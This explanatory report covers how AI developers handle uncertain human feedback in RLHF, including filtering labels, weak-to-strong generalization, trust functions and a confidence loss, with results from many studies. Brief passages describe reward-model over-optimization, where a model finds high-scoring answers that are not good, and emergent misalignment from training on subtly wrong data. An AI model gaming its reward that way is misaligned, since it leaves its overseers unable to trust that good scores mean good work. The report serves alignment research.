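# Discarding Uncertain Human Feedback or Learning From It on Tasks Too Hard to Judge

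## How human feedback trains a model, and where human judgment gives out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good result but people can recognize one, as with a helpful reply, a faithful summary or a simulated robot's backflip. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, and as tasks get harder they often cannot. Sometimes they realize this and say they are unsure. What developers should do with those unsure judgments is an open question in AI safety. It is an awkward one because the tasks on which a capable model most needs supervision tend to be the ones where its supervisors are least sure.

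In this report, the judge is whoever supplies the judgments, whether a person, a person with AI assistance, or a weaker model standing in for a person. Each judgment is a label, and the student is the model that learns from the labels.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

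The reward model exists because human time is scarce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, which can take thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could grade. They showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these answers and graded everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

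The mathematics is short. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, calculates the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B from the gap between their scores. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. If the scores are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of picking A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice. Suppose the current scores give A a 95% chance. If the judge picks A, the loss is about 0.05 and the scores barely change. If the judge picks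 B, the loss is about 3 and the scores change much more. An unexpected label therefore affects the scores more than an expected one, even if the label is a mistake.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the same formula to text. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The researchers then trained the language model to maximize, in its basic form,

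r(answer) − β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Push hard enough on a proxy and the model finds answers that score well without being good, a failure that Lambert discusses under the name over-optimization. With the penalty in place the method worked well: the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

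The reward model learns from relatively few labels but scores many answers that no person ever saw, so a systematic mistake in the labels can affect all of those scores.

RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. When a program can check the result, as with many math problems or code that comes with tests, developers can reward correct results without a judge. The problems with human judgment therefore arise mostly in work that no program can check.

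### Why a label can be bad

People disagree even on everyday requests. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper calls these rates "quite high". But quite different problems can cause disagreement, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone.

The question may have no single right answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports low agreement among its labelers and notes that many of its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar. Two careful readers may prefer different endings for a story, and more time would not settle their disagreement.

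A label is uncertain when there is a right answer but the judge finds it hard to determine and knows this. For example, a reviewer halfway through an unfamiliar proof may guess that it holds and admit to guessing.

In other cases there is a right answer, but the judge is confident in a wrong one and gives a wrong label. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs. A reviewer who misses the bugs has no reason to doubt the code.

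When there is only one judge, uncertainty shows up plainly only on hard questions that the judge recognizes as hard. A judge can feel certain about a matter of taste, and it takes a second judge to show that others disagree. A confident error looks the same as a confident correct label. A second judge may expose the error, but not if they share the first judge's blind spot.

The formula handles random errors better than systematic ones, which follow a pattern the student could learn. Bradley-Terry assumes that the judge errs at random, and more often when two answers are close in quality. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This allowance keeps the predicted probability of any choice from falling below 5%, which limits how far one absurd label can shift the scores,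 but it does not correct for systematic errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, warns that a model that leaves out a judge's systematic bias can infer the judge's preferences poorly.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time on some type of comparison. With enough labels, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which weakly favors the better answer. Now suppose the judge picks the better answer only 20% of the time, because the worse one looks polished. The best-fitting gap is then log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so the reward model favors the worse answer quite strongly, and more labels of the same sort would only strengthen that preference.

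### A judge and 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and marks each grade "sure" or "unsure". Every question has a right answer, so differences of taste don't affect the grading.

| Answers | Number | Judge's confidence | Right grades | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | Sure | 570 (95%) | 30 |
| Recognizably hard | 300 | Unsure | 180 (60%) | 120 |
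| With a hidden flaw | 100 | Sure | 20 (20%) | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | | 770 (77%) | 230 |

The 300 uncertain labels are 30% of the total but contain 120 of the 230 errors, a little over half. The obvious remedy is filtering, or removing labels that seem unreliable from the training set. Filtering out these 300 would raise the accuracy of the remaining labels to about 84%.

Discarding the uncertain labels would also throw away 180 correct ones and all supervision on recognizably hard work. Coverage is the share and kinds of cases on which the student receives any label. Here it would shrink to the routine answers and the answers with hidden flaws that the judge took for routine, and most of those flawed answers were graded wrongly. The student might still handle hard work well if what it learned on easy work carried over, but no label would train it on recognizably hard work directly. On the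 other hand, the discarded labels are only modestly better than chance, since 180 are right and 120 wrong on a yes-or-no question where random guessing would get about 150 right.

Researchers have long discarded uncertain feedback. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that they could not compare two clips, an option now known as abstention, and dropped those pairs from the data. They kept ties, with a label split evenly between the two clips. The InstructGPT contractors had instructions to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Neither choice seems to have done much harm in its setting, since more clips were always available and nobody badly needs a model to master unintelligible requests.

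### When the hard cases are the point

Discarding uncertain feedback does more harm when the student is meant to handle the hard cases. Leike describes the problem as two lines on a graph. As AI improves, the difficulty of the tasks it can attempt rises, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model beyond that point. The term also covers the proposed remedies, which help a judge evaluate work the judge could not reliably evaluate alone. In the code example, a second model could point to a suspicious line, and confirming that a line is a bug is much easier than finding it.

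In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no classification for which nobody has the true labels, such as whether a statement is true or whether a person came to harm somewhere in a long series of an AI agent's actions. Leike thought in 2024 that hired judges could still usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good, but most wanted to supervise a harder task, judging whether a piece of alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) is good.

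*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program published in August, measured how limited human judgment is on a task close to that one. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

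Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher outside the pair 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, strong-confidence preferences matched 68% of the time. Neither strong confidence nor discussion helped much alone, with 59% agreement among strong-confidence preferences before discussion and 49% among all preferences after it. The higher agreement also applied to few cases, since only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion were strong-confidence preferences.

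For their final test set, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that an individual researcher matches these expert labels 77% of the time. (The invented judge also scores 77%, by coincidence.) The estimate is a little indirect because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where a direct check was possible, agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs selected for being clear, and experts agreed far less across the proposals as a whole. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts were right, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful results.

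The recorded discussions also show several kinds of bad label mixed together. In 21% of disagreements, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and there may be no single right way to weigh them. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. People in either position can easily be confident and wrong. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which have a right answer that nobody knows yet.

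One commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The objection is fair. More time would probably have removed much of the misreading, but it is less clear that it would have settled what the researchers expected of future AI systems. Giving the job to a model would not have helped either. The best one in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as chance.

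### Four policies for the uncertain labels

A developer holding the invented judge's 300 uncertain labels has four broad options. The first is to discard them, train on the 700 labels the judge is sure of, and rely on the student to extend what it learns to harder work. The second is to train on the judge's best guess in every case, hoping that scattered errors partly cancel and that a capable student ends up better than the judge, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. The third is to give the judge an AI critic, a discussion partner or more time before collecting the label. The fourth is to count uncertain labels for less than confident ones, or to send the uncertain cases to a better judge.

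The policies can be combined. Baig and colleagues combined two by having their researchers talk first and then keeping only the labels those researchers were sure of.

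## The case for training only on labels the judge is sure of

A large language model has already learned much of what it needs to write a proof or review code by the time anyone collects feedback on it. The argument for discarding uncertain labels is that training on human judgments mostly shows the model which of its existing abilities people want it to use. A few hundred or a few thousand clear examples may be enough for that, even if they all come from easy cases. If so, a developer gains little by keeping labels that the judge was guessing at, and the wrong ones would teach the model the wrong thing.

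In the example of the judge and 1,000 answers, discarding the 300 uncertain labels raises label accuracy from 77% to 84% (590 of 700). The loss of information also looks small. By information theory's standard measure, a yes-or-no label that is right 95% of the time carries about 0.71 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. All 300 uncertain labels together carry about as much information as 12 of the judge's labels on routine answers. This calculation assumes random errors and leaves out the lost coverage of hard work.

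The filter also changes the mix of errors. Before filtering, 80 of the 230 wrong labels (35%) came from answers with a hidden flaw. Afterward, the same 80 make up 73% of the remaining 110. The student trains on fewer wrong labels, but most of them now follow a pattern it could learn, and no filter based on the judge's confidence can remove these 80. How much this matters depends on how often real judges are confidently wrong.

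### How much damage wrong labels do

Some recent experiments suggest that wrong training data can do harm well beyond the subject it covers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one area at a time, such as cars. The models then gave harmful answers in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The amount of misalignment depended on the fraction of the data that was incorrect. Subtly incorrect advice produced slightly more misalignment on average than obviously incorrect advice, which is a concern when the judge misses subtle errors.

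In the same study, 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which also supports the idea that a pretrained model needs few examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in good data can hide the problem. Its experiment combined misaligned recipes with benign ones of the same form, using 3,000 fish dishes and 3,000 others. Whatever the mix, the models gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. They did give misaligned answers when a question contained cues related to the bad part of the training data, and did so more often when that part had been larger. This favors removing bad labels over diluting them with good ones.

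Which errors remain in the training data may matter more than how many. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them 20% of the time. So a filter that removes half the errors could remove much more or much less than half the harm.

Researchers chose the data in these experiments because it was bad. A tired reviewer's wrong guesses about difficult proofs are probably less consistent, and the experiments don't show that such guesses would make a model broadly harmful. They do make it harder to assume that a modest share of wrong labels will average out.

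### Filtering in preference training

Developers already filter preference data, though they use different signs of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues dropped incomparable pairs but kept ties, which they considered quite informative as long as ties were not too common.

Later projects have discarded more. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators rated their chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained on the pairs in the top two categories and discarded those with similar answers. It did this for both the reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves rather than on a separate reward model's scores.

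NVIDIA's datasets use disagreement between annotators instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three to five people rate each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers dropped a pair if anyone said that neither answer was valid. Otherwise they kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points. They rounded the average of the three ratings to a whole number, so 1, 2 and 2 became 2, and −1, 1 and 1 became 0. They published the pairs that came out as 0 but did not train reward models on them.

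*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the previous dataset in the series, dropped 10% of its tasks under the same two-point rule, on the grounds that annotators' ratings did not allow a confident estimate of the true preference. After outlying ratings were also removed, agreement rose to 0.843 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right.

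A better check on a label is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) asked people to compare chatbot answers that did or did not draw on their personal information. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. Even the clear preferences therefore changed about a quarter of the time. The researchers then used only the 291 clear preferences out of 821 usable judgments. The 75 repeated comparisons are weak grounds for discarding the other 530, because the gap between 74% and 59% could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

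These examples show that filtering is normal practice, but they support filtering on hard tasks less strongly than they seem to. "Slightly better" can mean that the judge is unsure, or that the judge is quite sure the two answers are about equally good. Dropping a pair of equally good answers loses little, since either would do. Dropping a pair loses more when one proof is valid, the other is worthless, and the judge cannot tell which is which.

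Dropping difficult pairs may also help even if their labels are correct. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by training models on half of a preference dataset and checking how badly those models predicted the preferences in the other half. They then trained new models only on the easier pairs. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general chatbot requests, by 9% to 16% compared with ordinary DPO.

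Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs did harm mainly because they were beyond the models' capacity, rather than because they were mislabeled. To test whether wrong labels were to blame, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, but not that they were close to random. If 60% of the labels on hard pairs were right, reversing them all would leave only 40% right. The damage was also greater in the dataset with known labeling errors than in the cleaner one, so noise may well have played a part.

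Their results suggest that a fixed filter won't suit models of every size. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs.

When Meta prepared coding examples for Llama 3, it used earlier versions of the model to grade each example for correctness and style, and kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which returned those prompts to the training data.

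### Filtering a weak model's labels

Researchers need to know the true answers to measure whether filtering produces a better student on questions the judge finds hard. In weak-to-strong experiments, they use questions with known answers. A small model acts as the judge and labels the questions for a larger student, while the researchers hold back the correct answers for scoring.

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, filtered labels by how consistently the judge answered. They put each question to the weak model in several forms, either by reordering the answer choices or by having GPT-4o reword it. They then calculated the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are:

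S(x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here x is the question, p(y) is the share of attempts that produced answer y, and the sum runs over the different answers. Suppose five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the entropy is about 1.05. Five identical answers would give 0, and five different ones would give 1.61. Guo and Yang kept the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. In all four of their datasets, labels became less accurate as entropy rose.

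Students usually did better when trained only on the labels the judge was sure of. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for sentences, a Llama 2 judge was right 80.1% of the time. A Llama 3 student scored 78.6% after training on all the judge's labels, 86.1% after training on the filtered ones and 89.1% after training on true labels. Across 16 combinations of models and datasets, filtering beat unfiltered training in 14, tied in one and lost in one. The filtered set was larger than the unfiltered one because it contained several versions of each question. When Guo and Yang cut it to the same size, filtering still lost only once.

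One of the largest gains from filtering is a little suspicious. On a set of ethical judgments, the same student scored 60.5% when trained on unfiltered labels, more than 18 points below its judge, and 80.9% when trained on filtered ones. Copying the judge's mistakes cannot by itself make a student that much worse than the judge. Something else probably went wrong in the unfiltered training, and the gain may come from avoiding that problem. On grade-school math, where the judge was right only 5.8% of the time, filtering raised the same student's score only from 7.1% to 7.4%.

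Guo and Yang suggest that the method could work for human annotators, since it needs only their answers. But people would remember the question, and asking it several times multiplies the cost. The method also misses confident errors, because a judge with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer to every version and score an entropy of 0.

Earlier results were less encouraging. The OpenAI researchers who introduced weak-to-strong experiments in 2023 tried training the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak judge was most confident. The judge's confidence generally matched its accuracy, so it should have been a reasonable basis for filtering. But on both language tasks and chess puzzles, the filter helped only when the labels were around 60% accurate, and stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The invented judge, at 77%, is in the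 range where the filter didn't help.

Guo and Yang still saw gains with a judge that was 80% accurate. They kept half of the questions, whereas the OpenAI team discarded at least four-fifths of the examples, and a capable student may lose more from having so much less data than it gains from cleaner labels. On the language tasks, the OpenAI labels were also probabilities. A judge that was 55% sure gave a label of 0.55, so uncertain judgments already had less influence on the student and a filter had less to add. That cannot explain the chess result, where the labels were single moves. The OpenAI tests were preliminary, and the team had not fully tuned each method, so the results are stronger evidence against severe confidence filtering than against filtering in general.

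*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes instead discarding the labels that the student doesn't need. The student predicts whether it can answer a question correctly, then trains on its own answer if so and on a smoothed version of the judge's label if not. This keeps the judge's errors from affecting questions the student can already answer, but it uses the judge's labels only on questions that are hard for the student, which may well be hard for the judge too.

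### Trust functions

The strongest recent evidence for filtering comes from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that a weak model's expressed confidence is a poor guide on complex tasks because models can be confident in fluent wrong answers. The model's internal activity may still differ between right answers and wrong ones. Their method uses that difference:

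1. The weak model answers questions from a source with known answers, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the weak model's internal state at the end of each answer, as a long list of numbers. They then train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right.
3. The weak model answers questions from a new source, and the trust function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
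4. The researchers keep the answers with the highest scores and train the student on them.

They measured success by recovery, the share of the benefit of true labels that the student gets without them:

Recovery = (score with the method − score before training) / (score with true labels − score before training)

OLMo2-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model, averaged 73.8% on five multiple-choice tests before training and 81.2% after training on true labels, a gain of 7.4 points. Training on unfiltered labels from a 1-billion-parameter model raised its average to 74.7%, recovering 12% of that gain (0.9/7.4). Training on the same number of labels chosen by the trust function raised it to 80.9%, recovering 96% (7.1/7.4). The table compares OLMo2-13B with the largest student from another model family, Qwen3.

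| Labels used for training | OLMo2-13B score | Recovery | Qwen3-14B score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| Unfiltered | 74.7% | 12% | 86.0% | 87% |
| Weak model most confident | 75.1% | 18% | 85.7% | 83% |
| Weak model most confident after seeing five worked examples | 77.9% | 55% | 86.5% | 93% |
| Highest trust scores | 80.9% | 96% | 87.1% | 101% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |

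Filtering by the weak model's own confidence barely helped OLMo2-13B, although showing the weak model a few worked examples first made its confidence much more useful. Qwen3-14B had little room to improve because unfiltered labels already recovered 87%, and the trust function added only 1.1 points.

The choice of measure affects how bad unfiltered labels look. Many weak-to-strong studies use performance gap recovered (PGR), which starts from the weak judge's score, whereas recovery starts from the untrained student's. The judge for OLMo2-13B scored 43.1%, so unfiltered training had a PGR of 83% and trust filtering had one of 99%. But the student would have had a PGR of 81% without any training, so recovery better reflects what the labels contributed.

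In another experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small Gemma 3 model to label about 7,500 math problems and kept the 500 labels with the highest trust scores. Training on those labels raised a Llama 3.1 student's score from 45.8% to 51.1%, nearly matching the 51.7% it reached with true labels. Training on unfiltered labels lowered the score to 43.0%, and training on the labels Gemma was most confident about lowered it to 41.3%.

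Five hundred examples were enough because the student could already do much of the math. On chess puzzles, where the students scored zero before training, they learned almost nothing from 500 examples, even with true labels. A student with 4 billion parameters needed 10,000 examples to reach about 30%.

The chess experiments also suggest that part of the benefit people attribute to removing errors may come from choosing good questions. About 95% of the labels that the trust function selected matched the official answers. Correcting the rest did not improve Qwen3-14B, which scored 43.6% with the corrections and 44.1% without them. It scored only 39.9% when trained on the same number of true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but that does not seem to explain the gain for the larger students, which did no better when trained on random puzzles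 of matching difficulty than on unfiltered ones.

The method has several limits, which matter most on tasks too hard to judge. It needs true labels from a related source, and it works better with more of them. In chess, a trust function ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 labeled examples, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000. Alignment research lacks the large stock of easier problems with known answers that mathematics has.

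On OMNI-MATH, a collection of hard math problems, only 69% of the labels selected from one weak judge were right. Students trained on the selected problems still recovered 89% to 92% of the benefit of true labels, but unfiltered labels already recovered 73% to 85%. Filtering did not always match true labels on other tasks either. On chess, OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% with trust filtering, compared with 54.5% with true labels.

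A trust function also depends on the format of the task. One trained on chess ranked right answers to multiple-choice questions above wrong ones only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Trust functions transferred much better from one multiple-choice test to another.

In the multiple-choice and math experiments, the researchers also used true answers, but only to decide how many labels to keep. A developer without true answers would have to choose that number some other way. Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer a procedure that uses a small sample of true labels from the new task to find a safe cutoff. When they aimed for at most 10% errors, it kept 16% of the available labels.

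Finally, the weak model in these experiments stands in for a person, and nobody can record a person's internal state in this way. A developer with human judges would have to rely on signs such as stated confidence or agreement between judges. Both did worse than the trust function in the main experiments that included them.

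## The case for training on the judge's best guess in hard cases

The argument for keeping uncertain labels, like the argument for discarding them, rests on the assumption that a capable student already has most of the relevant ability. If the student doesn't have to learn the answers from the labels, wrong labels may do little harm. The judge's best guesses on hard cases can still help by indicating which task people care about and how it extends to difficult work.

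In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. On this view, the judge's labels only have to bring out what the model already knows. The model might then solve hard problems for which the judge can give only incomplete or flawed labels.

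Flawed labels on hard cases may even help a student learn the right rule when clean labels on easy cases fit several rules equally well. Suppose a student could learn either to approve valid proofs or to approve proofs that look like textbook proofs. The two rules may always agree on routine proofs, so no number of routine labels would separate them. On the invented judge's 300 recognizably hard answers, a student following the correct rule would match 180 of the labels, while a rule unrelated to the judge's guesses would match about 150. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But this works only if the judge's errors are close to random. If the judge guesses by approving whatever resembles a textbook proof, the wrong rule will fit the labels better than the right one.

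### How a weak-to-strong experiment works

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, tested this argument with a small language model as the judge. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained a small pretrained model on true labels for part of the data, then had it label the rest.
2. They trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score, the ceiling, estimates how well the student could do with a perfect judge.

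The student trained on all the labels, including those for questions the judge found hard. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

The main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − judge's score) / (ceiling − judge's score)

If the judge scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The student has closed half the gap between its judge's performance and its own potential. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the judge, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling. The PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the judge and the ceiling have similar scores.

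### What the students recovered

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that students beat their judges in almost every setting tested, but by amounts that depended heavily on the task. They tested students on yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. They also tested them on chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, and on the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

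| Task | PGR from ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | Best addition in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest judges, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | Intermediate models |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement | Extra training on the text of the answers |

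The weakest result was on reward modeling, the task closest to what human judges do in RLHF. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without using people's preferences between the answers, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment then brought PGR to 30% to 40%, but finding that moment required true labels, which a developer would not have for a hard task.

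Another experiment supports the idea that weak labels elicit existing knowledge. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activity without changing the model. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for whole models trained on true labels. When the researchers first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with true labels, the probe reached 78%. Training on a flawed judge's answers had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, although fitting the probe still required true labels.

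The student's knowledge also doesn't have to come from text that contains the answers. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%.

But if labels mainly indicate the task, a plain instruction or a few examples in a prompt might work as well as training. Burns and colleagues put five examples with the judge's labels in the student's prompt, without any training. For the largest students, this matched or beat ordinary training on weak labels. On chess, some students trained on labels from much weaker judges did worse than the same models without training.

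In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026), two students responded very differently to poor labels. The Qwen judge found the best move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, but a 14-billion-parameter student trained on its unfiltered labels reached 38.1%, close to the 39.9% it reached with true labels. The OLMo judge found the best move in 28.5%, but its largest student reached only 38.3%, compared with 54.5% with true labels. The first student recovered about 95% of the gap between its judge's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels (the PGR), and the second recovered about 38%.

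The students probably scored zero before training because they weren't yet giving moves in the expected form, not because they knew no chess. Mostly wrong labels can still teach the form of an answer, which may explain much of the Qwen result. That would be a modest kind of elicitation. The OLMo student had more to gain from correct moves, and the judge's errors hurt its performance.

### Training the student to trust its own answers

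A student trained to reproduce the judge's labels may learn the judge's mistakes along with the task. To reduce this risk, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, a second term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the judge. For a yes-or-no question, the objective is

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, s)

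Here f is the student's current probability of "yes", w is the judge's probability, and s is the student's own answer after rounding to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's answer counts. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction f fits a target q:

CE(f, q) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

Since q enters this formula only as a multiplier, the two terms combine into one with a blended target:

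L = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αs)

Suppose the judge's label is 0.4, a weak "no", and the student's rounded answer is 1, or "yes". With α at 0.75, the confidence loss pushes the student toward a target of 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, a fairly strong "yes". Ordinary training would have pushed it toward the judge's 0.4.

At this weight, even a fully confident judge cannot move the target to the other side of 0.5. If the student's rounded answer is "yes", the target always lies between 0.75 and 1. The judge's labels influence the target most at the start, because α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training. The researchers used a final weight of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

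They also adjusted the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch of questions counted as "yes". This constraint was reasonable because their language datasets contained equal numbers of each answer. It is harder to apply when nobody knows the right proportion, or when the answer is a piece of writing rather than a choice between two options.

With the smallest judge and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. But the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, presumably because their confidence improves less on the judge's. It also had no benefit or did harm on some datasets where larger models scored worse even with true labels.

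Filtering uses the judge's confidence to decide which cases to keep, while the confidence loss keeps every case and uses the student's confidence.

The difference is largest when the judge is confidently wrong. If the judge is 95% sure that a flawed program is correct, a filter keeps the label. If the student's rounded answer is that the program is incorrect, the confidence loss turns the label of 0.95 into a target of about 0.24. This helps when the student is right, but when the student is wrong, the same calculation overrides the judge's correct label and reinforces the student's mistake. The method therefore relies on the student knowing the answer and already understanding which question the judge is trying to answer.

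*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* takes a similar risk by trusting the student's own answers on some questions. Its predictor of the student's success was trained only on the ARC science questions but worked reasonably well on other tasks. Developers might therefore be able to use questions they can check to learn when to trust a student, then apply what they learn to questions they can't check. However, going from ARC to other benchmark questions is a much smaller step than going to work nobody can judge.

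Later tests of the confidence loss on preference data have been less impressive. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement when GPT-2 models learned from a dataset of harmlessness preferences. The test used a mild version of the method, with α set to 0.2 to limit instability in small batches. At that weight, the target in the example above would be only 0.52. Swapping the student's and the judge's predictions in the cross-entropy, so that the student's prediction becomes the target, gave consistently better results.

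### Reaching a strong student in smaller steps

On chess, weak labels worked much better when the judge and the student were close in size, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. In this method, the judge labels data to train a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a larger one, and so on. They put two intermediate models between the original judge and the final student and used 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

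Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. With one large step, accuracy leveled off as students grew, but with several small steps it kept rising. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modeling. This makes sense because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so there was less reason to split one large step into several.

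In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the idea with Qwen3 models on chess, starting from the judge with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, directly from the first judge | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, through intermediate models | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered by trust score, directly from the first judge | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
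| Filtered by trust score, through intermediate models | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |

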